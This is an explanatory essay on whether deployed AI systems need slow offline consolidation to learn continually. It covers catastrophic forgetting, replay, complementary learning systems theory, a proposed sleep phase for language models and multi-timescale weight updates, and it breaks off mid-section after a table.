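# Does learning from experience need slow offline consolidation? How fast deployed AI systems can learn

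## Why new learning overwrites old learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from changing experience without losing what one already knows. People can do this. A pianist who takes up the violin can still play the piano. Artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, do it badly. A network that trains only on something new tends to lose much of what it could do before. Brains seem to avoid this by first storing an experience quickly and then slowly working it into older knowledge, partly during sleep. Neuroscientists call the second step consolidation, and it turns a fragile new memory into a lasting one. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems need something similar. If they do, that limits how fast they can learn once deployed.

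### Weights, context and memory stores

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they store everything the network has lastingly learned. To train the network, developers give it an example, measure how far its output is from the one they want (the "loss"), and calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. This set of directions is called the gradient. They then move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss and repeat the process with the next example. The size of the step is called the learning rate.

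A language model is a network that predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides language model training into three stages: pre-training on a vast body of text, fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and alignment, which adjusts the model to human preferences. All three change the weights. The developer then saves the result as a checkpoint, tests it and releases it, and the weights normally don't change after that.

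A released model can still use new information. Its context is the text it can read during one session, so if a user pastes in a manual, the model can answer questions about it. Many systems also have a memory store, a set of notes or records outside the weights that the model can read in later sessions. But without the context and the notes, the model is the same as it was on release day.

Repeating pre-training to update a model's weights is far too expensive to do often, and Chen and colleagues add that privacy rules put much useful data out of reach. Training only on new data costs less, but it overwrites what the network learned before. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically, on old and new data together. According to the 2026 overview *A Brief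 Introduction to Continual Learning*, nobody yet ships live weight updates from user data at scale. Developers release versions with further training every few weeks and rely on retrieval and memory in between.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material alone. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named it in 1989, after an experiment with sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Within five passes through the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten passes and 0% after 15.

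People given a comparable task forget much more gradually. In an older experiment that French also describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then had to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory of the first list faded gradually, but when McCloskey and Cohen simulated the task, their network again lost the first list abruptly.

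Some interference was unsurprising, because training on a second task moves the weights away from the values that suited the first. But the many small changes do not mostly cancel out in their effect on older knowledge, although Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that they would. The network was large enough to hold both sets of knowledge. As van de Ven and colleagues stress, the same network can learn both tasks if the training alternates between them (interleaving), so the forgetting comes from the order of the examples.

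A network that gives wrong answers may still retain some of what it learned. French describes later tests in which a network that seemed to have forgotten its first task relearned it very quickly, so some trace must have survived in the weights. In other cases, the loss was more complete.

To compare systems, researchers need a number. The usual one is the forgetting measure F. Suppose a model learns T tasks one after another. For each task except the last, take its accuracy at the end of that task's own training and subtract its accuracy at the end of all training. F is the average of these drops:

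F = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ (accuracy on task i just after learning it − accuracy on task i at the end)

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced the same quantity with the opposite sign in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* and called it "backward transfer". A negative F means that later learning improved performance on the earlier tasks. Definitions of F vary slightly, so values from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports both F and a variant that measures the drop from the best score the model ever reached on a task.

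In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits in 20 successive tasks, each with the images rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, F was 0.08 and the final average accuracy was 53%. Five passes raised F to 0.40 and lowered the accuracy to 43%, because more practice on each task gave the network more to lose and did more harm to what it had learned from the others. When the experimenters shuffled all 20 tasks together, the same network reached 89% after five passes.

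F should never be reported alone, though, because a model with frozen weights learns nothing, so it loses nothing and scores a perfect zero. A learner has to be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough to keep old ones, and changes that improve one often harm the other. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. Average accuracy also hides this trade-off. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a model with 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as one with the scores reversed.

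This overwriting matters less for modern language models than the 1989 result might suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the checkpoints they came from, on 12 public benchmarks. It counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before the further training and wrongly after it, because learning one fact does not make up for losing another. It also corrected for guessing, since two sets of random guesses on yes-or-no questions would show 25% "forgetting". Losses were low to moderate overall, and larger on questions about culture and general knowledge. Many models improved in mathematics and logic, though one mathematics model got worse in many subjects. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and had gone through large, carefully prepared training runs, unlike a system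 that learns from whatever its users bring it.

### A worked example with two inputs

A model with two weights is enough to show how new learning overwrites old learning. Its weights are w = (w₁, w₂), and it answers an input x = (x₁, x₂) with w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It must learn to answer 1 to (1,1) and 0 to (1,0). Both weights start at zero. The training rule, full correction, makes the smallest change to the weights that gets the current answer exactly right, which it does by adding a multiple of the input to the weights.

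| Step | Weights | Answer to (1,1), should be 1 | Answer to (1,0), should be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1, correct the first | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Round 1, correct the second | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Round 2, correct the first | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Round 2, correct the second | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Round 3, correct the first | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
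| Round 3, correct the second | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

After the first correction, the model gives the right answer for (1,1). The second correction lowers w₁ to zero, and because w₁ supplied half of the first answer, that answer falls to 0.5. This forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity, since the weights (0,1) give both answers exactly. Repeating the two corrections in turn moves the model toward those weights. The remaining error halves with every round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and is below 1% after seven rounds.

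The halving follows from the angle θ between the two inputs, which is 45 degrees here. The weight settings that answer the first input correctly form a straight line, and those that answer the second correctly form another. The two lines cross at (0,1), also at angle θ. A full correction moves the weights by the shortest route from one line to the other, which multiplies their distance from the crossing by cos θ. A round has two corrections, so it multiplies the distance by cos²θ, which is one half at 45 degrees.

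The pace depends on how similar the inputs' directions are. If cos θ is 0.95, the inputs point in nearly the same direction, so each round removes less than a tenth of the error and it takes about 45 rounds to reach 1%. If cos θ is 0.1, the inputs are nearly perpendicular and one round is enough.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved the general version, for tasks with many examples and models with any number of weights. In the worst case, the smallest non-zero angle between two tasks determines how quickly forgetting falls as the tasks are repeated. The researchers also found that after a single round, forgetting is worst at 45 degrees and vanishes when the inputs are parallel or at right angles. Nearly parallel tasks cause little forgetting at first, because weights that fit one almost fit the other. But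 each correction then undoes most of the previous one's progress, so these tasks have the most error left after many rounds. Some sequences of tasks make a learner forget nearly everything if it sees each task only once, whereas cycling through a fixed set always brings forgetting down towards zero.

So overlap causes the interference, and the amount of overlap determines how many rounds of interleaving a learner needs. In larger networks, the overlap is between the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside the network, and French identifies it as the main cause of catastrophic forgetting there too. One could try to remove the overlap by giving each memory its own weights, but shared weights also allow a network to generalise, or apply what it knows about one case to a similar one. French notes that networks with more separate activity patterns generalised less well.

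The cos²θ rule, however, holds only for a learner that corrects one example at a time and ignores the other. If the model has just reached (0.5, 0.5) and has kept a copy of the first input, it can preserve its first answer by raising w₂ exactly as much as it lowers w₁. One such step takes it to (0, 1) without forgetting anything. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method similarly stores some old examples and alters any update that would make the network worse at them. Evron and colleagues' theorems are about linear models like this one, and they apply to neural networks only where training behaves almost linearly, as it can in very wide networks.

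### Interleaving and replay

Interleaving requires old examples, but a system that learns during deployment receives mostly new ones. With replay, the system stores or regenerates past examples, and the network trains on them again, either alone or mixed with new ones. Training usually minimises the loss on the new data plus a weighted loss on the replayed data, which penalises changes that help the new task but hurt the old one.

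Language models have an advantage here, because they can generate their own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits. Under ordinary training, learning each new task erased the model's ability to do the earlier ones, much as in 1989. The researchers then froze a copy of the model before each new task, used it to generate examples of the old tasks, and mixed these into the new training data. This eliminated the forgetting without any stored examples. The method also preserved almost all the general knowledge of a model with a billion weights that was learning to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. In that case, the training penalised any change in the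 model's predictions on text it had generated itself.

Replay cannot help a network with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues took a tiny model that had trained on 17,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight and found that they could improve its Spanish only at the expense of its English. A model of the same kind trained on 20 tokens per weight had room for both. A lack of capacity can therefore cause forgetting, although it did not cause the classic cases.

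Replay also takes computing, since the network spends part of its training on things it already knows. A lower learning rate reduces forgetting too, but Marek and colleagues found that it increases the number of training steps in proportion, while replay let them train at a high rate with little loss. It is still unclear how much old material a system has to replay. Van de Ven and colleagues note that small amounts can be enough, and mention a proposal to replay only the old items that resemble the new ones. That might work because inputs at right angles do not disturb each other, as in the worked example.

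### Three meanings of learning fast

"Fast" learning can mean learning with a short delay, from few examples or with little computation. The delay is the time between an experience and its effect on what the system does. For learning in the weights, this is the update cycle, which runs from the experience to the release of a model whose weights reflect it. Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given number of experiences, regardless of how long it takes.

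The number of examples, the amount of computing and the delay can easily vary separately. In the worked example the model always learns from two examples, but it needs two corrections when the inputs barely overlap and about 90 when cos θ is 0.95. The delay is negligible in both cases on any modern computer. A company that retrained its model every night on millions of conversations would have a delay of a day and need a lot of computing. A note in a memory store takes effect within seconds, from one experience and with almost no computing, and leaves the weights unchanged.

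A memory takes a night to settle in the brain, but whether an AI system would need a similar delay depends on what takes up the time. If the brain spends the night making many passes through the same material, faster hardware could shorten the delay to almost nothing. If the time goes to something else, faster hardware might not shorten it as much.

### Three positions

The slow-offline view is that lasting learning needs gradual consolidation in a separate offline phase, when a system takes in nothing new and only reworks what it has stored. This view is modeled on the brain as described by complementary learning systems theory, in which a fast-learning hippocampus is paired with a slow-learning neocortex (as summarized in *A complementary systems account of word learning*, Davis and Gaskell, 2009).

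The online-update view is that a system can safely use online learning while it works, updating its weights from each experience as it arrives. People who hold this view think catastrophic forgetting is a fault of particular training methods, and that better update rules and replaying old experiences alongside new data can keep the forgetting small.

The memory-and-retraining view is that memory stores plus frequent ordinary retraining are enough for continual learning. Its supporters see continual learning mainly as an engineering problem, to be solved with better context handling, richer memory and more frequent checkpoints. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* counts the AI researcher Nathan Lambert among them.

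## The case that lasting learning must be slow and offline

The slow-offline view goes back to complementary learning systems theory, which grew out of a puzzle about amnesia. People who lose the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, lose their recent memories but keep their old ones, so the old memories must be stored elsewhere, probably in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, asked why the brain does not store memories in the neocortex straight away, and why moving them there takes so long (15 years or more in some patients). Their answer came from artificial neural networks, so it ought to hold for AI systems that learn in the same way.

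The argument is that a learner generalises by giving similar things overlapping internal codes, so a change made for one thing also alters its answers about others. The system that generalises must therefore change only slightly with each example and keep mixing old examples with new ones. But there is often only one chance to learn something, so a second system must record new experience at once and hold it until the slow system has learned it.

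### Overlapping codes

McClelland and colleagues repeated a simulation by the psychologist David Rumelhart to show how overlap is useful. The network receives a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and must activate every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". Eight units between the input and output represent the concept through their pattern of activity. The researchers trained the network on mixed facts about plants and animals in 500 passes, making small changes to its connections.

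At first the codes were close to random. After 25 passes, the code for "oak" was still more like the one for "canary" than the one for "pine". By 200 passes the plants had separated from the animals, and by 500 the trees, flowers, birds and fish had formed separate groups. The training data contained no similarity scores, but similar things required similar answers, so their codes became similar.

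The benefit appeared when the researchers taught the network only what a sparrow is (a bird, an animal and so on), mixing this in with the old facts. The network developed a code for "sparrow" close to its codes for "robin" and "canary". It then correctly answered questions about what sparrows have and can do, which it had never been taught. Where robins and canaries differ, its answers about sparrows were a compromise between the two.

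Separate codes would prevent interference, but they would also prevent this kind of inference. Keeping the regular facts in a shared system and storing only the exceptions separately would not fully solve the problem, because most exceptions are partly regular. In the word "pint", the p, n and t have their usual sounds and only the i is irregular, so a learner that stored the whole word separately would not use what it knows about the other three letters.

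### The penguin simulation

McClelland and colleagues then taught the trained network an awkward new fact, that a penguin is a bird but swims and cannot fly. They tried two methods with the same step size. In focused training, they trained the network repeatedly on the penguin facts alone. In interleaved training, they added the penguin facts to the full set about plants and animals and continued training on the whole set.

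Focused training taught the network about penguins much faster than interleaving did, but it damaged the network's other knowledge. The network began to give the penguin's answers for all animals and, to a lesser extent, for plants. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish swim and don't fly, but its answers about other birds became far worse. The damage was milder than in McCloskey and Cohen's simulation, in which a network learned one list of word pairs and then another, but much greater than under interleaving, which caused hardly any.

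Interleaving was slower because the network spent most of its training on other facts and learned less from each presentation of the penguin. It learned less because, as in the two-input example above, the corrections partly undid each other. Training on the penguin facts moved the weights one way, and training on the facts about robins and canaries moved them back, until the network found weights that suited both.

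Because the step size was the same, the simulation isolates the effect of mixing. It is good evidence that a network with shared codes needs old examples alongside new ones. But the interleaved network learned new and old facts in one continuous stream, so the result is not evidence that learning needs a pause.

### Why the steps must be small

McClelland and colleagues give two reasons for small steps, and the first is statistical. Any single experience is partly accidental, and the general learner is after what many experiences have in common. Suppose it keeps an estimate w of some regularity, such as how often two features occur together, and adjusts it after each observation x:

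w ← w + ε(x − w)

Here ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If ε is 1, the estimate equals the last observation. With a smaller ε, it becomes a running average, and if the observations are independent, its variance settles at ε/(2 − ε) times that of a single observation. The estimate is therefore about as accurate as a plain average of 19 observations when ε is 0.1, and of 199 observations when ε is 0.01.

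The second reason applies even without noise. Training calculates the best direction for each weight as if the others will stay fixed, but then moves all of them at once. In a network with several layers, the effect of changing one weight depends heavily on the weights in later layers. Small steps keep the calculation roughly valid, but large ones can make the weights swing back and forth.

A learner with a learning rate of 0.01 moves only 1% of the way towards each observation, so it cannot remember an event it has seen only once. Both reasons therefore support learning at two speeds, slow for regularities and fast for particular events.

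"Slow" in this argument refers to how much is learned per example, not to elapsed time. The learning rate can also start high and fall. The best way to estimate an average, for instance, is to move the estimate 1/n of the way toward the nth observation, so the steps shrink as observations accumulate. McClelland and colleagues suggest that young brains may learn faster for this reason, and that simple associations may not need to be learned as slowly as complex ones because they show up in small samples. A deployed language model has already trained on a vast amount of text, so it would be at the stage of small steps for most general knowledge, though it might not be for a new customer's filing system.

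### What the second store has to do

In the theory, the hippocampus is the fast store. It records each event in a sparse code, with few active neurons and little overlap between events, so it can make large changes without much interference. Later it reactivates the event, and the neocortex takes another small step towards learning it. McClelland and colleagues summarised the process in an equation for the strength of the neocortical memory, S_c, which depends on the strength of the hippocampal one, S_h:

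change in S_c per day = C × S_h × (1 − S_c) − D × S_c

The first term is what the neocortex gains from reactivation, and the second is what it forgets, at rate D. S_h also decays, so the transfer has to happen before the original fades. The important quantity for AI is the consolidation rate C, because it is the product of the learning rate ε and the number of reactivations per day. The statistical argument gives a reason to keep ε small, but no reason to reactivate memories rarely.

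In the brain, reactivation may well be rare. The researchers simulated an experiment in which monkeys learned which object in each of 100 pairs hid a reward. The best-fitting version used a learning rate of 0.03 and reactivated a freshly learned pair about 1.5 times a day, among some 50 unrelated background items. For pairs learned 15 weeks before surgery, the simulated neocortex had trained on each pair only 63 times on average, including the original lessons. A computer can run 63 training steps on a network of that size almost instantly. The weeks-long delay came from the reactivation schedule, and a machine could run on a different schedule as long as it could also replay the old material.

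One can speed up the slow system only so far relative to the fast one. In *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*, Remme, Bergmann and colleagues (2021) modelled a circuit in which signals reach the same neurons by a direct route and a slightly longer, indirect one. The indirect route stores a memory first and then trains the direct route. If the direct route learned to completion, it would copy only what the indirect route held at the time, and older memories would be lost when the indirect route replaced them. The direct route therefore has to take longer to learn than the indirect route keeps its memories. Again, this constrains the ratio between two speeds and leaves the absolute speed open.

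A second store is also useful for choosing what to replay. A network that picks its own strongest memories for further training will strengthen those again and neglect the rest. Ecker and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting*, list this "runaway consolidation" among the problems modellers have found, and conclude that the choice cannot rest on strength in the neocortex alone. However, they are sceptical about consolidation in general. A memory model without consolidation can explain much of the behavioural evidence for it, such as the benefit of a quiet interval after learning. In such a model, the interval helps because it makes the learned items stand out more in time.

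Interleaving requires old examples, but in McClelland and colleagues' theory these need not come from an offline phase. They can come from the environment, when a familiar situation recurs, from rehearsal and reminiscence while awake, or from spontaneous reactivation in sleep. McClelland and colleagues do speculate that the two main kinds of sleep work together. In this account, the hippocampus replays new events in deep sleep, these prime related older knowledge in the neocortex, and dreaming sleep then activates that knowledge, so that new and old alternate closely. That would make sleep a convenient time for interleaving, but not the only possible time.

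### When copying should stop

The 1995 theory explains why the transfer should be gradual, but it doesn't rule out transferring every memory. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, argue that complete transfer can do harm because experience mixes regularities with coincidences. A girl who spends a day at a lake with her father may learn that some birds swim and that fresh strawberries are sweet. She may also notice that her father's shirt matches the strawberries, but her predictions would get worse if her brain built this into its general knowledge.

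Their model has three parts. The "teacher" stands for the world and turns 100 input numbers into one output through fixed weights, then adds noise. The "student" stands for the neocortex and is a network of the same shape that has to learn those weights. The "notebook" stands for the hippocampus and stores each example in one step, using 2,000 units, of which about 5% are active for any one memory. The researchers stored 100 examples in the notebook, which replayed them to the student repeatedly. They separately tracked the error on the stored examples and on new examples from the same teacher.

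The notebook recalled the stored examples accurately from the start but was nearly useless for new ones, because a new input with 100 dimensions is almost never close to a stored one. The student's error on the stored examples fell steadily in every condition. Its error on new examples depended on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the teacher's regular output relative to the noise. Without noise, the error on new examples fell throughout the replay. At a ratio of 4, it fell at first and then rose as the student began to fit the noise in its 100 examples. At a ratio of 0.05, almost any replay increased it.

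A single weight is enough to see why. Suppose the true value has an average square of S, and one noisy observation of it has an error with variance V. The student starts at zero and moves a fraction k of the way to the observed value. Its expected squared error is then

(1 − k)² × S + k² × V

The first term is the error from what it has failed to learn, and the second is the error from the noise it has absorbed. Their sum is smallest at k = S/(S + V). The table gives the resulting errors as multiples of the error from learning nothing.

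| Signal-to-noise ratio (S/V) | Best fraction to copy | Error at the best fraction | Error after full copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

With one weight and a ratio of 4, full copying does little harm. It does much more harm in the simulation, where the student has as many weights as examples. That is just enough to fit every example, and doing so often requires very large changes to the weights, which magnify the noise.

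Sun and colleagues therefore propose that consolidation stops when further replay would harm prediction, and that the notebook keeps the details. To find this point, the system could hold back 10–20% of the stored examples and stop when the student gets worse at predicting them. It could also estimate the noise from the statistics of the examples, or from how quickly the student learns at first, since predictable material is quicker to learn. The researchers doubt that the brain uses exactly these methods, and it would be surprising if it stored some memories only for testing.

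In this theory, a relationship is predictable if the student can learn to predict it reliably, whether or not it is simple or frequent. That Paris is the capital of France is arbitrary but perfectly reliable, so it should be consolidated in full. A rule counts as noise if it is too complex for the student or depends on something the student cannot observe. A rumour that thousands of users repeat to a language model should be consolidated less than a single reliable correction, although a system that went by frequency would do the opposite.

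The researchers also compared the full system with a student that had no notebook and saw each example once, with its learning rate optimised throughout. When there was little noise, the full system generalised better from the same number of examples. The gap was greatest when there were about as many examples as weights, and it disappeared when data was abundant, because fresh examples made replay unnecessary. Replay therefore improves sample efficiency when experience is scarce.

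This comparison is between a system that uses examples repeatedly and one that uses each example once. Neither replays old examples between new ones while it keeps working, so the result doesn't show that replay has to happen offline. The argument for stopping early gives a different reason for delay. A system with 100 examples can immediately estimate how predictable they are, but one with only one or two may have to wait for more to arrive, and faster hardware would not shorten that wait.

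It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models. The mathematics covers linear networks that learn from given answers, and Sun and colleagues point out that some machine-learning methods fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. It is also unclear how to measure the predictability of an ordinary day's experience.

### A sleep phase for language models

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at Google and Cornell, applies the theory directly to language models. It divides a model's time into a wake phase, in which the model receives input, and a sleep phase, in which it receives little or none and trains on text it generates itself. The proposal builds on the researchers' earlier design, Hope, in which a chain of memory blocks updates at different rates while the model works. Blocks early in the chain change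 often and later ones rarely, so knowledge moves gradually from fast-changing weights to more stable ones.

They consider this online form of consolidation useful but insufficient. It strengthens whatever the model retrieves and may neglect the rest. Each update reflects only the current context, so it misses how the new knowledge relates to the old. It also stores everything at the same level of detail in the same number of weights, which delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

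The remedy for the last problem is to add weights. The memory blocks are mixtures of experts, meaning that each contains several small sub-networks and a router that chooses among them for each input. Before a fast block overwrites its contents, the model activates a new expert in the next, slower block. The new expert consists of two thin matrices and has few weights. (In practice the weights can be there from the beginning, switched off.)

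The transfer then takes three steps. First, the system calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it. Second, it trains a student version of the model to behave like a teacher, which is the current model. The student has the updated fast block, which has lost some of the recent knowledge, plus the new, untrained expert, and training changes only that expert. Third, the system applies the update, switches on the trained expert and clears the experts that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block, which makes room for new material.

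Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's behaviour. Usually a large model teaches a small one, but here the student has more weights than the teacher. The student learns partly from text the teacher has written and partly from its own text (on-policy data), where the teacher's probabilities for each next token show where the two differ. Behrouz and colleagues found that the student could absorb knowledge this way and still not use it well, so they added a second exercise. The student sees the beginning of a passage by the teacher and continues it, earning a reward if its continuation has the same meaning as the teacher's and similar wording.

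### Training on dreams

The second part of the sleep phase, "dreaming", is meant to improve the model as well as preserve it. It extends SEAL, an earlier method in which a language model learns to write its own training examples. Given material to learn, the model writes synthetic texts about it. While it writes, the routers also add a randomly chosen expert, which is intended to produce unusual combinations of ideas.

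The system uses gradients to judge which texts would change the weights most usefully, and keeps those plus a few random ones for variety. It trains a separate copy of the model on each text and tests the copy on a task. A text earns a reward of 1 if it improves the copy and 0 otherwise. The model learns from these rewards to write more helpful texts. This method needs a task with a score, which much everyday work lacks, although Behrouz and colleagues describe it as self-improvement without human supervision.

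The clearest results come from a test of factual learning. The model trained on encyclopedia passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and then answered questions about them without seeing the text. It trained on either a single passage or 200 passages in one run. In the 200-passage condition, it answered 974 questions.

| Method | One passage (% correct) | 200 passages (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
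| Untrained on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep method without random experts | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Sleep method without gradient-based selection | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Sleep method without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Dreaming accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the method beats ordinary fine-tuning by only two to four points. SEAL, which also trains on self-written examples, comes within three points of the full method. Restating new facts in many forms before training on them apparently matters most. This is a reason to process experience before storing it in the weights, and it could justify some delay, but a second copy of the model could do that work while the first kept answering.

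On abstract visual puzzles, the sleep method succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 72.5% for SEAL and 0% for a model that only saw examples in its context. The test had eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the lead over SEAL is 32 successes to 29, which is too small to rely on.

Behrouz and colleagues also tested the consolidation stage on competition mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, a model with eight billion weights scored 73.8% before training. Fine-tuning raised this to 75.5%, a standard reinforcement-learning method to 76.4%, a simpler form of self-distillation to 76.6%, and the sleep method to 79.2%. On two other contests, the sleep method beat the next-best method by about one point. Removing the extra weights lowered its score by about one point on each contest, and removing the imitation exercise lowered it by between one and two and a half points.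 Ordinary fine-tuning used a quarter of the compute for the same number of training steps, but took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores. These results support the training method but have little bearing on forgetting, since the model was not learning a succession of new things.

The experiments on continual learning address the question more directly. In one, models learned to sort texts into new categories that arrived in stages, including 150 kinds of user request in one dataset and 77 kinds of banking query in another. Hope with the added distillation did better than both plain Hope and a method that protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In another experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training. When the languages were presented one after the other, a model that relied on its context alone lost most of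 its gains. With three consolidation stages, the model did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

Performance on long documents fell when the slowest memory block was updated more often, which also supports the idea of two speeds. But adding more consolidation stages improved performance, so the best arrangement was a range of speeds in which the slowest block changed very rarely.

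The argument from capacity is less secure. Behrouz and colleagues attribute catastrophic forgetting to having too few weights, but the classic networks forgot tasks that they had ample capacity to learn. Extra weights can still help because they allow the old ones to stay fixed, and a model that is nearly full will need them. But interleaving was not invented as a substitute for extra weights, and a system can add weights at any time, not only offline.

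None of these experiments isolates the effect of the pause. The version with sleep adds weights, distillation and self-generated text to plain Hope, and it also pauses new input. No version makes the first three changes while input continues. The procedure leaves the running model unchanged until the new expert is ready, so a copy on other hardware could do the training while the original kept working, if the fast memory could hold whatever arrived in the meantime.

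## The case that weights can be updated while the system works

Supporters of online updates accept that new learning can overwrite old learning, but they don't think this requires a pause. How much an update for one input disturbs the answers to others depends on which weights it changes and in which direction. In the two-input example, a single step could correct one answer and preserve the other. A system that could reliably find such steps could learn from each experience as it arrived and wouldn't need an offline phase.

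Researchers have tried to update weights while a system works by letting different parts of the network change at different speeds, by changing very few weights at a time, and by choosing updates that alter the model's behaviour as little as possible. Some systems change their weights during a session and discard the changes afterwards.

### Fast and slow variables in one synapse

McClelland and colleagues assigned fast and slow learning to two separate systems. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, put both into every connection. They studied synapses, the connections between neurons, which correspond to the weights of an artificial network. A real synapse has a limited range of strengths, so each new memory partly overwrites earlier ones. In the extreme case where synapses have only two strengths, the number of memories that a network of N synapses can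 hold grows as log N if the synapses are easy to change. It grows as √N if they are hard to change, but each memory is then weak from the start.

In Benna and Fusi's model, a chain of hidden variables stands behind the strength of each synapse. They compare the chain to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse. Storing a memory means pouring some liquid in or taking some out, after which the levels slowly even out along the row. Each beaker has twice the area of the one before, and each tube has half the cross-section. If u_k is the level in beaker k, C_k is its area and g_k is the size of the tube to the next beaker, then

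C_k × (change in u_k per unit of time) = g_(k−1) × (u_(k−1) − u_k) − g_k × (u_k − u_(k+1))

with C_k = 2^(k−1) and g_k = 2^(−k−2). The time a beaker takes to respond is roughly C_k/g_k, or 2^(2k+1), so every extra beaker makes the slowest process four times slower. At one memory per time step, ten beakers cover about two million memories.

Liquid also flows back from the later beakers to the first. After a long run of strengthening, the later beakers are fuller than usual, so if a single weakening event lowers the level in the first beaker, they refill it. A synapse with a long, consistent history therefore resists change, even though it isn't frozen.

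With these sizes, the trace of a memory fades in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of memories that came after it. We can see why this is a good rate by treating a synapse's strength as the sum of all its past changes, each multiplied by a factor r(t) that shrinks with age. If the changes are random, all the other memories add noise to the one of interest, and the variance of this noise is proportional to the sum of r(t)² over all ages. For r(t) = 1/√t, that sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows only logarithmically with the number of memories. With a much slower decay, the noise would soon exceed the synapse's limited range, and with a faster one, memories would disappear sooner than necessary.

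Reading N synapses together improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N, so a memory stays detectable until √N × r(t) falls to about the level of the noise. With r = 1/t, as in the best earlier models, a memory stays detectable until about √N more have been stored. With r = 1/√t, that number rises to about N, or N/log N after allowing for the slow growth of the noise. For a human brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate the potential gain at a factor of almost ten million.

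Benna and Fusi confirmed the decay in simulations of 5.4 billion synapses with four to ten variables each, even though each variable could take only 40 values. New memories arrived continuously, so consolidation took place inside every synapse while learning continued. In a network with separate fast and slow variables that did not interact, the memory lifetime grew only with √N at best, and new memories started out weaker. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021), a later overview, gives the same √N limit for such mixed populations and adds that the near-linear lifetime requires well-tuned parameters.

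Old memories still fade in this model, but gradually. A memory followed by 10,000 others is a tenth as strong as one followed by 100. The model still works with large errors in the sizes of beakers and tubes, though it performs far worse if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. A more serious limitation for AI is that Benna and Fusi assume random, unrelated memories, as if some earlier process had already removed everything the memories share with existing knowledge. That leaves out the difficulty in the penguin simulation, where the network had to find weights that suited many related facts. The model is therefore good evidence that a system can store new things continuously without quickly losing the old ones, but it doesn't show that a system can learn general knowledge this way.

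### Different update periods in a language model

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, applied a similar idea to transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer's attention layers relate the tokens in the context to one another, and what they pick up lasts only as long as the context. Its feedforward blocks hold the knowledge from training and never change afterward. The chain of memory blocks in their Hope design, which they call a continuum memory system, consists of feedforward blocks that update at rates between these extremes.

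Each block collects corrections for a fixed number of tokens, its period C, and then applies them all at once:

new weights = old weights − sum over the last C tokens of (learning rate × gradient)

The block stays the same between updates, so hardware can calculate the corrections for a whole period in parallel. At any one time, only the few blocks due for an update need extra computation. The table shows how many updates three blocks with periods of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens would have had at different points.

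| Tokens read | Fast block | Middle block | Slow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 99,999 | 99 | 9 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

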